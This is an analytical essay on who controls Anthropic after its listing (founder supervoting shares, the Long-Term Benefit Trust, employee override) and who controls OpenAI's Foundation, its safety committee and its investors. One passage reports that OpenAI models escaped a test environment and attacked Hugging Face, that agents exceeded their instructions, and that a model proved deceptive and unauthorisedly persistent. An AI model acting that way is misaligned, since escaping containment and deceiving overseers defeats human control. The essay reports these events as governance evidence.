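The founders' share of the votes is far larger than their share of the company. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares. The fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5% of Anthropic, so the founders together own roughly 10%. They can also vote their Class A shares, which takes them above 50.1% of the votes when they agree.

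Class F earns nothing, but the founders who control it have a financial interest in the company, unlike the trustees. At the offer price of $83, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion. Each has pledged to give away 80% of it, which would leave about $4 billion. The pledges reduce what the founders personally stand to gain from releasing a risky model, though they may also care about how much they give away.

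The founders can give away shares without losing control. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say in the Class F vote. Three founders who did so would together own less than 0.1% of Anthropic but could still control a majority of the general vote.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, Class F's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. There are seven founders, so a tie requires an abstention or a departure. Suppose one founder has left and the other six divide three against three, while Class A holders favour a proposal by 70% to 30%. Class F then contributes 35.1 percentage points of the total vote in favour and 15 against, and Class A adds 34.9 and 15. The proposal wins by 70% to 30%, the same result as if Class F did not exist.

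This rule avoids paralysis, but it also means that more than half of the founders must agree to use the 50.1% to defend the Trust. If they split evenly, the Class A holders decide the stockholder vote, and most of them bought their shares to earn a return.

Class F disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days. Accounts differ on which founders count. The September plan mentioned a minimum shareholding, while Lichtenberg refers to LLC membership. The difference could matter if a founder left Anthropic for a competitor but kept the shares.

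### Who can now end the Trust

The founders cannot end the Trust's power through an ordinary charter amendment if the Trust and its directors resist. The founders' Class F stock is enough to carry the general stockholder vote, but the board, where the Trust fills most seats, would have to propose the amendment. Class T would also vote separately on losing its right to elect directors.

The Trust has weaker protection on matters that do not directly affect its own shares. Class F votes alone can be enough for stockholders to approve a merger, a sale of the company or a change to its stated purpose, unless the charter requires more. The Trust would then have to rely on its directors to refuse, which gives it another reason to fill its fourth seat, still empty at the end of October.

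The override clause is more dangerous to the Trust. Mowshowitz, who read the registration statement closely, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This fits what is known about Class E, the employees' stock. Anthropic told investors that it carries votes "only on certain limited matters", which *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes as "specified protections". The September account of a tie-breaking vote suggests that employees might decide the outcome if the founders and the Trust disagree about the Trust's future.

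The exact threshold is unconfirmed. Neither the cover page of the registration statement nor Mowshowitz's list of conclusions gives a percentage, though the full prospectus or the new charter may well state it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 33 documents were filed with the registration statement, but it is unconfirmed whether the Trust Agreement is one of them.

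How easy the override is would depend on the voting rules as well as the percentage required. Employees might each have one vote or vote in proportion to some other measure, and the percentage might be of all employees or only of those who take part. A waiting period would matter even more. If the founders could call and finish a vote in a weekend, the Trust would have no time to explain itself, whereas a three-month delay would give people time to calm down. Management also hires and dismisses the employees who vote, so the electorate could slowly become friendlier to the founders without any rule change.

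The fate of the old stockholder override is also unclear. Its separate votes relied on Series A and other preferred stock, which are not among the five new classes. But the override could also be met by a single count of 85%. If the Trust Agreement still contains that alternative, the founders could reach 85% with Class F and about 70% of the Class A votes, without asking employees. Nothing in Mowshowitz's summary suggests that this route survived, but the Trust would be considerably weaker if it did.

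### If outside investors want the Trust gone

Suppose the Trust's directors delay a profitable model, and the share price falls by a third. Outside investors then want to abolish the Trust, but the founders want to keep it.

The Trust would prevail even if every Class A holder voted against it, because they would have 49.9% of the general vote and the founders would have 50.1% through Class F. Amazon and Google could not help them, because Anthropic's Class N shares have no vote on the question. Buying all the public shares would not help either. The investors could not elect any director against the founders' wishes, so they would have no way to get an amendment proposed.

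If the founders divided evenly, Class F's votes would follow the Class A votes, and the investors could win the stockholder vote. The board would still have to propose the change, and the Trust would still have its separate class vote. The investors probably could not use the override either, if it depends on the founders' agreement.

Class F strengthens the Trust's position against investors by fixing the founders' share of the votes at a majority, however much stock the company sells. Previously, the Trust's position depended on how many votes the founders owned. Investors can still sell their shares, refuse to provide more money or go to court, but they cannot remove the Trust by vote.

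### If founders and employees want the Trust gone

Now suppose the founders want to release the model and most employees agree with them. On Mowshowitz's reading, they override the Trust, the founders through Class F and the employees through Class E. The investors' views make no difference, unless the old 85% count survived.

With all four of the trustees' seats filled, their directors could act first and dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did. But the founders and employees could then vote to end the Trust's power. If the general vote then filled the Trust's former seats, the founders would elect the entire board and could reinstate him. Anthropic's staff might therefore be able to get their chief executive back by a lawful vote, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's staff did.

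A high threshold might not help much in such a crisis. About 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return, enough to meet almost any supermajority rule. The threshold would matter more in a quieter dispute, such as one over a six-month delay, where employees might well be divided.

There is still a good argument for giving employees this vote. They can already defeat a guardian by leaving, and a formal vote is less destructive than the collapse of the company. A vote also forces the founders to persuade the people who know most about the models, some of whom joined because of the mission. Before the listing, employees could not block an agreement between founders and investors to set the Trust aside. If the founders now need the employees' consent, sceptical employees can save the Trust by voting no.

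The argument has a weakness, though. A threat to resign shows that people feel strongly because resigning is a sacrifice, while voting takes almost no effort. An employee who mildly preferred the founders' plan would never have quit over it, but might well vote for it. Employees also own shares or hope to, and Class E gives them a say over the Trust just when the Trust may be about to reduce the value of those shares.

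The Trust's formal security depends on keeping the support of either the founders or the employees, because removing it would take both groups acting together. The founders have a majority of the general vote, but removal also requires the board's proposal and the Class T vote. Employees have no general votes in Class E, and without the founders they would have nobody to join them.

### If most of the founders have left

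Class F would not end at once if most of the founders left. If four of the seven leave, the share keeps its full 50.1%, and any two of the remaining three can decide how to vote it. The override would then need the agreement of two founders and enough of the employees, which is easier to obtain than the agreement of four founders. The Trust may be most exposed during this period, especially if the remaining founders are those who care most about growth.

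If a fifth founder leaves, the 90-day period starts. Until it ends, the last two could presumably still use Class F if they agree. Once Class F expires, the Class A holders control the general vote and can elect three directors, while the Trust still elects four. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust will then run Anthropic. It would have this position because its Class T right to a board majority does not expire with Class F.

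KSL reports that the board would also divide into three groups of similar size, with each director serving a three-year term. Public investors could then replace only some of the directors they elect in any one year. Staggered boards were once a common defense against hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since gone back to electing all directors annually. The arrangement adds little protection for the Trust, since investors could never elect more than three of the seven directors. It mainly protects the other directors from being voted out all at once. If the staggered terms also covered the Trust's directors, they could delay the trustees in replacing them, unless the charter let the Trust remove its directors at any time.

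It is less clear who could override the Trust at this stage. If the override requires the Class F vote, it would seem to lapse with Class F, and the trustees would be very hard to remove. A handful of people whom nobody else elected would then control one of the world's most valuable companies. Someone who trusts the trustees might welcome that, but the lack of any outside check would look much worse if the trustees became incompetent or friendly to one political faction.

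Anthropic's registration statement provides for the possibility that the Trust's Class T stock ceases to exist, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the stock, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. This safeguard is modest, because the provisions leave directors wide discretion and the new holder would choose most of the directors.

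### Anthropic's reasons and the response

Anthropic justifies the founders' special votes by saying in its filing, quoted by KSL, that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The seven founders own only about a tenth of the company, and without special votes their influence would have shrunk as public shareholders bought in. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* treats Class F and the Trust as two parts of a design that keeps long-term control away from whichever investors buy the most stock.

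The design makes sense if outside investors are the main threat to the mission. At OpenAI, the threat also came from the chief executive and nearly all the staff, who opposed the board. Class F protects the Trust from the stock market by giving the founders more power, but it does not protect against a mistake that the founders and their employees make together. This may never matter if the founders remain as cautious as they say they are. However, a body like the Trust is most useful when the people running a company have stopped being cautious, or have persuaded themselves that a release is safer than it is.

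Lichtenberg notes that big investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years, yet companies keep adopting them. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. According to data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, technology companies that have listed since 1980 with two or more classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This is somewhat reassuring for investors, but it does not prove that founder control improves results, because founders of the most promising companies can demand better terms. It also has little bearing on Anthropic's Trust, since founders at most such companies do not share power with a body that might want to give up revenue.

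In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, legal scholar Frazier (2026) and corporate law scholar Roberto Tallarita discussed the filing as an experiment in corporate governance. Popular AI thought the structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but objected that it leaves decisions about AI safety and access to a small group. It also warned against the common mistake of adding or subtracting the founders' 50.1% and the Trust's majority of the board, which are different powers.

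Mowshowitz complained instead that the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He reads it as saying that the company does not intend to slow development of the most advanced models alone, only as part of an industry-wide effort. This could make the Trust's power harder to use. OpenAI told its early investors to think of their investment in the spirit of a donation, and they still wanted Altman back. Investors who bought Anthropic's shares on the understanding that it would not slow down alone might be even angrier if the Trust's directors decided that it should.

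Investors bought the shares despite the unusual structure. The public offering raised about $81 billion, not counting extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy, and the stock closed at $88.91 on November 20, about 7% above the offer price. Investors may have decided that the Trust is good for the company, or that it will never do anything expensive. They may also have reasoned, as Mowshowitz did, that the founders and employees could overrule it if it tried. Nobody can tell from the share price which of these investors believe until the Trust opposes something they want.

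## OpenAI's rules since October 2025: what the nonprofit controls and what could undo it

The OpenAI Foundation can lose most of its rights only if its own board agrees. No known clause lets OpenAI's stockholders or staff override the Foundation, whereas Anthropic's founders and employees can probably override that company's Trust by voting together. OpenAI's rules protect the Foundation well against outsiders, but they do less to protect the mission from the Foundation's own directors, nearly all of whom also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, the company they oversee.

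### How the nonprofit kept control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control over the company and its AI. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, while a wealthy nonprofit would "pursue charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science."

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had begun a review on October 9 in response to earlier news of the plan. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The campaign group Not For Private Gain, which includes former OpenAI staff, also opposed the plan, arguing in *An Open Letter* in April 2025 that giving up control would threaten OpenAI's charitable purpose.

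OpenAI reversed course on May 5, 2025, and said the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. In a letter to Bonta's office ten days after the reversal, OpenAI (2025) called it the nonprofit board's own decision, made after "serious deliberation" and talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. Both accounts can be true, but it is not very reassuring that two state officials had to prompt the nonprofit to keep its own power.

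Critics doubted that the new arrangement would give the nonprofit much control. Until then, the nonprofit had managed the business through an entity it owned, so it could make any decision itself, whereas a controlling stockholder mostly elects directors. Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out in May that those directors would have the ordinary PBC duty to balance the mission against investors' financial interests. If they chose profit, the nonprofit could dismiss them, but their replacements would have the same duty and might feel bound to make the same choice.

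OpenAI's recapitalization, which closed on October 28, 2025, replaced the old capped-return interests with ordinary stock. The OpenAI Foundation received 26% of that stock, then worth about $130 billion. It also received a special class of stock, Class N, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, agreed not to object, on nearly identical conditions.

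### What the Foundation controls

The Foundation's power over OpenAI Group comes mainly from its Class N stock. As long as it holds that stock, under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only its board can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
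- amend the article of its charter that states its public benefit;
- sell the company or material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- issue or create stock that votes on the election of directors, with an exception for some Class B stock;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that harms the Class N holder disproportionately.

The last item seems to have been drafted with the Delaware cases in mind. It covers changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", much like the wording that protected preferred stockholders in 1998, so a conversion like The Trade Desk's would probably not avoid the approval requirement. Its weak point is the word "disproportionately", because a change that hurt every class of stock equally might not need the Foundation's approval. The separate approval right over asset sales would let the Foundation block a deal like Unilever's transfer of Ben & Jerry's Israeli business,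 provided the assets were material to OpenAI as a whole.

OpenAI Group's charter also requires its directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This unusual duty answers much of the criticism from May, because it would also bind any replacement director.

The duty covers only "safety and security", and OpenAI has not publicly explained what that phrase means. If a new model worked as intended but would put millions of people out of work within a year, that would surely bear on whether AGI benefits humanity, but directors could class it as an economic issue and weigh it against revenue. Not For Private Gain regrets in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the duty does not explicitly extend to other matters where profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

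The Foundation holds its most direct power over AI models through its board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require OpenAI Group to reduce a model's risks, and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum also required a contract between the two organisations giving the committee an "effective approval right" over safety and security actions. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

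OpenAI Group must also give the Foundation the staff, research and access to models that it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

### How each power could be lost

| Power | Who could end or weaken it | What California's attorney general must receive |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing directors and approving the six kinds of act | The Foundation's board, by giving up its Class N stock or consenting to an amendment | 21 days' notice of an amendment; no express mention of giving up the stock |
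| The mission-only duty | OpenAI Group's board and stockholders, with the Foundation's consent | 21 days' notice if the mission itself changes |
| Halting a release | The Foundation's board, by changing the committee's authority | Advance notice of material changes, with no set number of days |
| The committee's contractual approval right | The Foundation and OpenAI Group, by amending their contract | A prompt copy of any material amendment |

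The Foundation would lose the most by giving up its Class N stock, since its right to appoint directors and its six approval rights all depend on holding it. The memorandum leaves that decision to the Foundation's board. Giving up the stock would probably count as a change of control, which requires 21 days' notice, but the list of events requiring notice does not name it. The directors would still owe a duty to the mission, so they would need to believe, or at least argue, that the mission was better off without the Foundation's control. This is plausible, because in 2023 even directors who cared mainly about the mission had reason to think that holding out would not help it.

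During the 21 days, the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed. But the memorandum gives the attorney general no veto, so if the Foundation went ahead despite an objection, a court would have to decide.

OpenAI's other stockholders cannot take away the Class N rights without the Foundation's consent. Their one way to act against the Foundation's choices is to remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI Group's charter lets holders of two thirds of the stock do this, but they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

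Suppose each share has one vote and there are 100 votes. The Foundation began with 26, so the other holders had 74 and needed 67, about nine in ten of their votes, to remove a director it supported. The Foundation would have needed 34 to block them alone. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that the Foundation's stake fell to about 22% if the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 all came from new shares. The others would then need about 86% of their votes. Each further sale of new shares would make removal a little easier.

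Even then, the investors could not choose the replacements. On a board of nine they could remove three directors a year, and the Foundation could fill all three seats with people who held the same views. The vote is a poor way to take over the company, but it might make directors who want to keep their seats more careful about annoying investors. The Class B exception lets OpenAI Group issue Class B shares for an acquisition without the Foundation's approval. If those shares count in the removal vote, a large acquisition would weaken the Foundation's ability to protect its directors.

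The committee's powers have the weakest protection. Its authority comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024 and has not published. Under the memorandum, the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, so abolishing that power would probably break the agreement. But the same paragraph provides for advance notice of "material changes" to the committee's authority, which implies that the board can make some. For example, a rule that the committee must object within 48 hours might make its power nearly useless without formally removing it. OpenAI would have to send material amendments of the approval contract to the attorney general "promptly", which could mean after they took effect.

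The memorandum also sets few limits on who can serve on the committee. It named Kolter as chair at the time of the recapitalization, and it bars him and any later chair from OpenAI Group's board. It doesn't stop the Foundation's board from replacing him with someone more compliant.

The memorandum has no expiry date and can end only if the Foundation and California's attorney general both agree in writing. It has no amendment procedure, so they could presumably also change it by agreement, without a public hearing. Attorneys general are elected, and Bonta's successor might care less about OpenAI or want something else from it. Delaware's conditions would presumably survive a deal with California, so OpenAI would have to persuade both states.

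### The same people on both boards

A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's commercial operating company signed the memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf. That may not be improper, but it shows how hard it is to distinguish the nonprofit from the business it is meant to oversee.

In early September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter were also directors of OpenAI Group. The same nine people are therefore involved both in OpenAI Group's requests for approval and in the Foundation's decisions on them. According to Not For Private Gain's September review, six of the ten have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo's company Quora is a large OpenAI customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that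 are also customers.

Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but its own board decides whether a relationship compromises a director's independence. Directors who also sit on the nonprofit's board must take yearly training in the separate duties of the two roles, given partly by OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer. The training can remind directors whose interests they are supposed to serve, but it can't do much if a director sincerely believes that what is good for OpenAI Group is good for humanity.

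The overlap has one advantage, which is that directors who also sit on OpenAI Group's board routinely see its budgets and product plans, unlike the outside directors of 2023. But if the overlapping directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint directors will mostly protect them from large investors such as Microsoft, and do little for the mission.

California and Delaware tried to limit the overlap by requiring that, within a year of the recapitalization, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. On September 9, 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee, announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and the safety committee. He presumably fills this seat, since his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) mentions no role at OpenAI Group.

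A company that wanted a docile board would be unlikely to choose Christiano, who wrote that there is a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. His influence will be greatest on the committee. He and Kolter have two of the 11 votes on the Foundation board, and the other nine members also serve the company.

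In 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors were enough to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which summarises evidence that David Schizer gave for Musk, dismissal now requires the votes of two thirds of OpenAI Group's directors who are not employees. Altman is the only employee on the nine-member board, so six of the other eight must agree, and any three can block his dismissal.

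Suppose five of the eight want Altman gone and three do not. The five fall short of the two-thirds they need on OpenAI Group's board. But all five also sit on the Foundation's board, where Kolter and Christiano could join them to make seven of 11. If that board decides by simple majority, it could remove the three dissenters from OpenAI Group's board, and the remaining five could then dismiss Altman unanimously. This would get around the two-thirds rule, but few boards would remove their own colleagues except in an emergency, and the extra step would give Altman's supporters time to organise.

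### Was it a good bargain?

Some critics thought the nonprofit already had no real control. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, which urged both attorneys general to reject the deal, argued that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023. If so, the nonprofit's formal right to appoint directors preserves very little. The way the 2023 crisis ended fits this view, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The nonprofit may still win a later dispute, especially if it uses a narrower power that provokes less resistance than dismissing a founder.

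OpenAI argues that the nonprofit kept control and became far richer. When it reversed its plan in May 2025, it also said it wanted to drop the cap on investors' returns, because the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies". The Foundation has announced a $25 billion commitment to work on disease and on protecting society from AI's risks.

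This wealth is a drawback, because a guardian should have little to gain from profit. According to 2023 reporting, the nonprofit owned about 2% of the business, though it was also entitled to all profits above the cap. By September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion. If holding back a model halved OpenAI's value, the Foundation would lose nearly $100 billion that it could have spent on its charitable work. The warrant adds a reason to hurry, because it pays out only if the share price rises tenfold by 2040. The directors do not own the Foundation's shares, so the incentive is not personal. Even so, Novo Nordisk's foundation, which has similar incentives, used its power to demand better business results.

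Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring throughout and still considered it contrary to the mission, but called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan. It most valued the mission-only duty and the committee's power to halt a release. It also welcomed the condition that OpenAI Group adopt the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. The Charter includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. This document is separate from the company's legal charter, and the promise would bind OpenAI Group only if it were written there.

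The group's verdict seems right, but it depends on the comparison. The Foundation did well compared with the 2024 plan, which would have left the nonprofit with no control over AI. But it lost a great deal from the structure before the recapitalization, when the nonprofit managed the whole business and could put the mission first in every decision. The old nonprofit was also supposed to govern AGI once OpenAI had built it, a right the Foundation no longer has. In exchange, the attorneys general obtained regular meetings with OpenAI and specific promises they can hold it to.

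### Who stopped the models in 2026?

The safety committee has used its power at least twice. Kolter told the jury in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also often delayed models by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

The delays are the best public evidence that the committee has real power. It is hard to judge how strong that evidence is, because the models, the dates and the lengths of the delays are not public. OpenAI may have accepted the delays because it respects the committee's authority, or because they were short, perhaps only a week, and did it almost no harm. The committee also existed before the recapitalization, so the delays may have happened before then.

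A harder test came that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company resumed the tests three days later.

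Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation. The committee's authority covers the development of models as well as their release, but it meets part-time and depends on staff to tell it about problems. According to Not For Private Gain, there is no public sign that the Foundation has any staff of its own to help oversee OpenAI Group. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That description is odd because the nonprofit's most important remaining power is over safety.

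OpenAI then slowed down three times within about two months.

| Decision | Reason OpenAI gave | Who publicly took responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some training, announced August 18 | To secure its research systems after the Hugging Face attack, and because its coming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking | The company |
| Pause in training its most advanced models, September | To add safeguards after agents exceeded their instructions | The company |
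| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 | The model fell short of safety and alignment standards | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems |

The evidence suggests that management made the decision in all three cases. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the August pause without mentioning the committee or either board. Under the procedures OpenAI introduced then, staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is sensible, since no committee of part-time directors could meet so quickly, but it means that managers will normally decide whether to interrupt training.

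The September pause and the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra also look like management decisions. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", and OpenAI had to balance the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour. The model had also been more deceptive than its predecessor in tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). Neither article mentions the committee.

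The committee may still have influenced the decision to shelve the model. CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes the committee as having the final say over new releases, including GPT-6 Astra, which came out on September 3. Managers who expect the committee to reject a model have a good reason to withdraw it first, and the public would not see that influence. Christiano joined the committee 19 days before OpenAI shelved the model, which suggests he may have had a role, but the poor test results are enough to explain the decision.

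If management did decide, these episodes show that OpenAI can hold back a valuable product, which is good news for safety. They show little about the Foundation's power, because Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down that month and the Foundation had nobody to overrule. That power would be tested if managers wanted to release a model and the committee refused.

### Before a listing

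OpenAI's chief financial officer told staff in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. As of early September, Not For Private Gain knew of no amendment to OpenAI Group's charter since the recapitalization and no step that would have required 21 days' notice to the attorneys general. There is no public sign that OpenAI has asked to weaken the Foundation's rights ahead of a listing.

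OpenAI will probably need the Foundation's approval for some part of a public listing. For example, the Foundation must agree in writing if the new public shares carry votes on electing directors. Like Anthropic's stockholders before their company's listing, the Foundation will have a strong reason to agree, because a listing would make it much easier to sell its enormous stake and spend the proceeds. Not For Private Gain calls for the Foundation to publish any approvals it gives and to confirm that its Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive the listing.

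New shares would also dilute the Foundation further. OpenAI's proposal that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake might also reduce the Foundation's stake. OpenAI has not said whether its own contribution would come from new shares or from existing holders. If the full 5% came from the Foundation, its stake would fall from about 22% to 17%, and the other stockholders, including the government, could remove a director with about 80% of their votes.

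One possible benefit of a stock market listing is that OpenAI might have to describe the committee's contract, which it has so far kept private. Investors would expect the prospectus to explain who can stop a product's release.

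## Investor contracts and employee shares: pressure that needs no vote

The OpenAI Foundation can refuse to change its own rights, but refusing can be expensive if investors have made their funding conditional on the change, as OpenAI's investors did twice before the recapitalization. Anthropic's largest partners have no general voting rights, but they supply its computing power and will release some of their funding only when Anthropic meets certain targets. Employees at both companies own shares that may lose value when a body responsible for protecting the mission intervenes.

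### Money with a deadline

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024), investors could ask for their money back if the company had not moved to a for-profit structure within two years. heise online's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co* describes the investment as bonds that would convert into just over 4% of the shares once OpenAI met the conditions. If it failed, the investors could demand repayment or try to negotiate a larger block of shares. The New York Times reported instead that the money would turn into debt, according to The Peak's *OpenAI closes record funding round*. On all three accounts, if OpenAI kept its structure, it could owe investors money or have to give up more shares, at a time when it was spending billions more than it earned.

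The Japanese investment group SoftBank made part of its investment in OpenAI depend on a restructuring. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out a commitment of up to $40 billion, of which SoftBank planned for co-investors to supply $10 billion. OpenAI would get $10 billion in April 2025 and up to $30 billion more in December. But the December payment would shrink to $10 billion unless OpenAI completed a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall", meaning a change to the order in which investors, staff and the nonprofit shared its profits. OpenAI had until the end of 2025 or, in certain circumstances, early 2026.

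Half of the $40 billion therefore depended on restructuring, so investors could pressure the nonprofit's directors without needing a vote. If the directors had refused to restructure in the summer of 2025, they would have put that $20 billion at risk, and the 2024 investors could have reclaimed another $6.6 billion a year later.

The nonprofit controlled OpenAI when the company accepted the 2024 terms, so it presumably agreed to them. Public Citizen's *OpenAI's For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise* argues that the nonprofit gave away its leverage by doing so, before negotiations over its future began. The criticism is fair, because a veto over restructuring is much weaker once the company has promised investors that the restructuring will happen. A guardian could protect itself by requiring its approval for any funding that depends on a change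 to its powers, and by refusing early, when a refusal does little harm.

### How much the deadlines explain

The deadlines explain the timing of the recapitalization quite well. It closed two months before SoftBank's main deadline, and SoftBank paid its own remaining $22.5 billion on December 26. According to PYMNTS, the conditional financing was roughly $19 billion, and losing it would have hurt OpenAI's plans for new data centres and a stock market listing.

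The investors' terms explain less well why OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control. SoftBank's published condition was about how profits would be divided and did not mention control. When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge, SoftBank's finance chief said that from its perspective nothing had really changed. The 2024 terms may have demanded more, since Public Citizen cites reports that OpenAI had promised those investors an end to the nonprofit's control. Even so, OpenAI met its deadlines, and the nonprofit still appoints the directors.

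OpenAI's managers also had their own reasons to restructure. In December, Hays (2024) reported in *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company* that the company's unusual form was making it harder to raise more money. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general in May 2025 that many potential investors had declined to invest because of it. Managers who already wanted to restructure may have welcomed a deadline, because it let them tell the nonprofit's board and the attorneys general that delay would cost billions. In that case, the contracts look partly like a result of the plan to restructure, rather than only its cause.

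Investors accepted a nonprofit that kept some power. In February 2026, four months after the Foundation received its Class N rights, SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI. *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (SoftBank, 2026) estimates that this would bring SoftBank's total investment to $64.6 billion, for a stake of about 13%. SoftBank may have decided that it could accept the Foundation's powers once returns had no cap, or that the Foundation was unlikely to use them in a way that was costly to investors.

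### Microsoft's rights before and after October 2025

Microsoft never had a vote on the nonprofit's board, but its contracts gave it a great deal of influence. Over three investments it obtained an exclusive licence to build commercial products from OpenAI's technology and a right to take part in "major decisions" affecting commercialisation, according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news outlet. It could also place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI.

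At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Satya Nadella testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to intellectual property but no control over OpenAI (Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026)). But another Microsoft witness, Michael Wetter, acknowledged under cross-examination that Microsoft had at one point contributed 98% of the capital in the for-profit entity and held effective approval rights over major corporate transactions, GeekWire reports. Wetter said Microsoft had never rejected a request. The approvals may have been a formality, or OpenAI may have avoided proposing anything it expected Microsoft to refuse.

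OpenAI's recapitalization was a major transaction, and Microsoft could have blocked it. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* describes how Microsoft agreed in exchange for new partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion. So the nonprofit could not reorganise its own company without compensating a commercial partner for its consent.

Luciano-Adams cites a 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that gave a target return of $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion, rising by 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it. That target was finite, but since October 2025 Microsoft has held about 27% of OpenAI's stock with no cap on its value. OpenAI has also committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft has gained rights to technology that OpenAI develops after reaching AGI, which the first agreements had excluded.

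It is unclear whether Microsoft kept any of its old approval rights, but it gained a say in the two-thirds stockholder vote that can remove directors. If each share has one vote, Microsoft began with 27% of the votes and the Foundation with 26%. Employees and other investors had the remaining 47%, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. If the Foundation opposed a removal, the other holders would need Microsoft's votes to reach two-thirds. They would still need them if the March 2026 funding diluted Microsoft as much as the Foundation, because they would have only about 55%. Microsoft can therefore protect a director whom the Foundation supports, or let the other investors try to remove that director.

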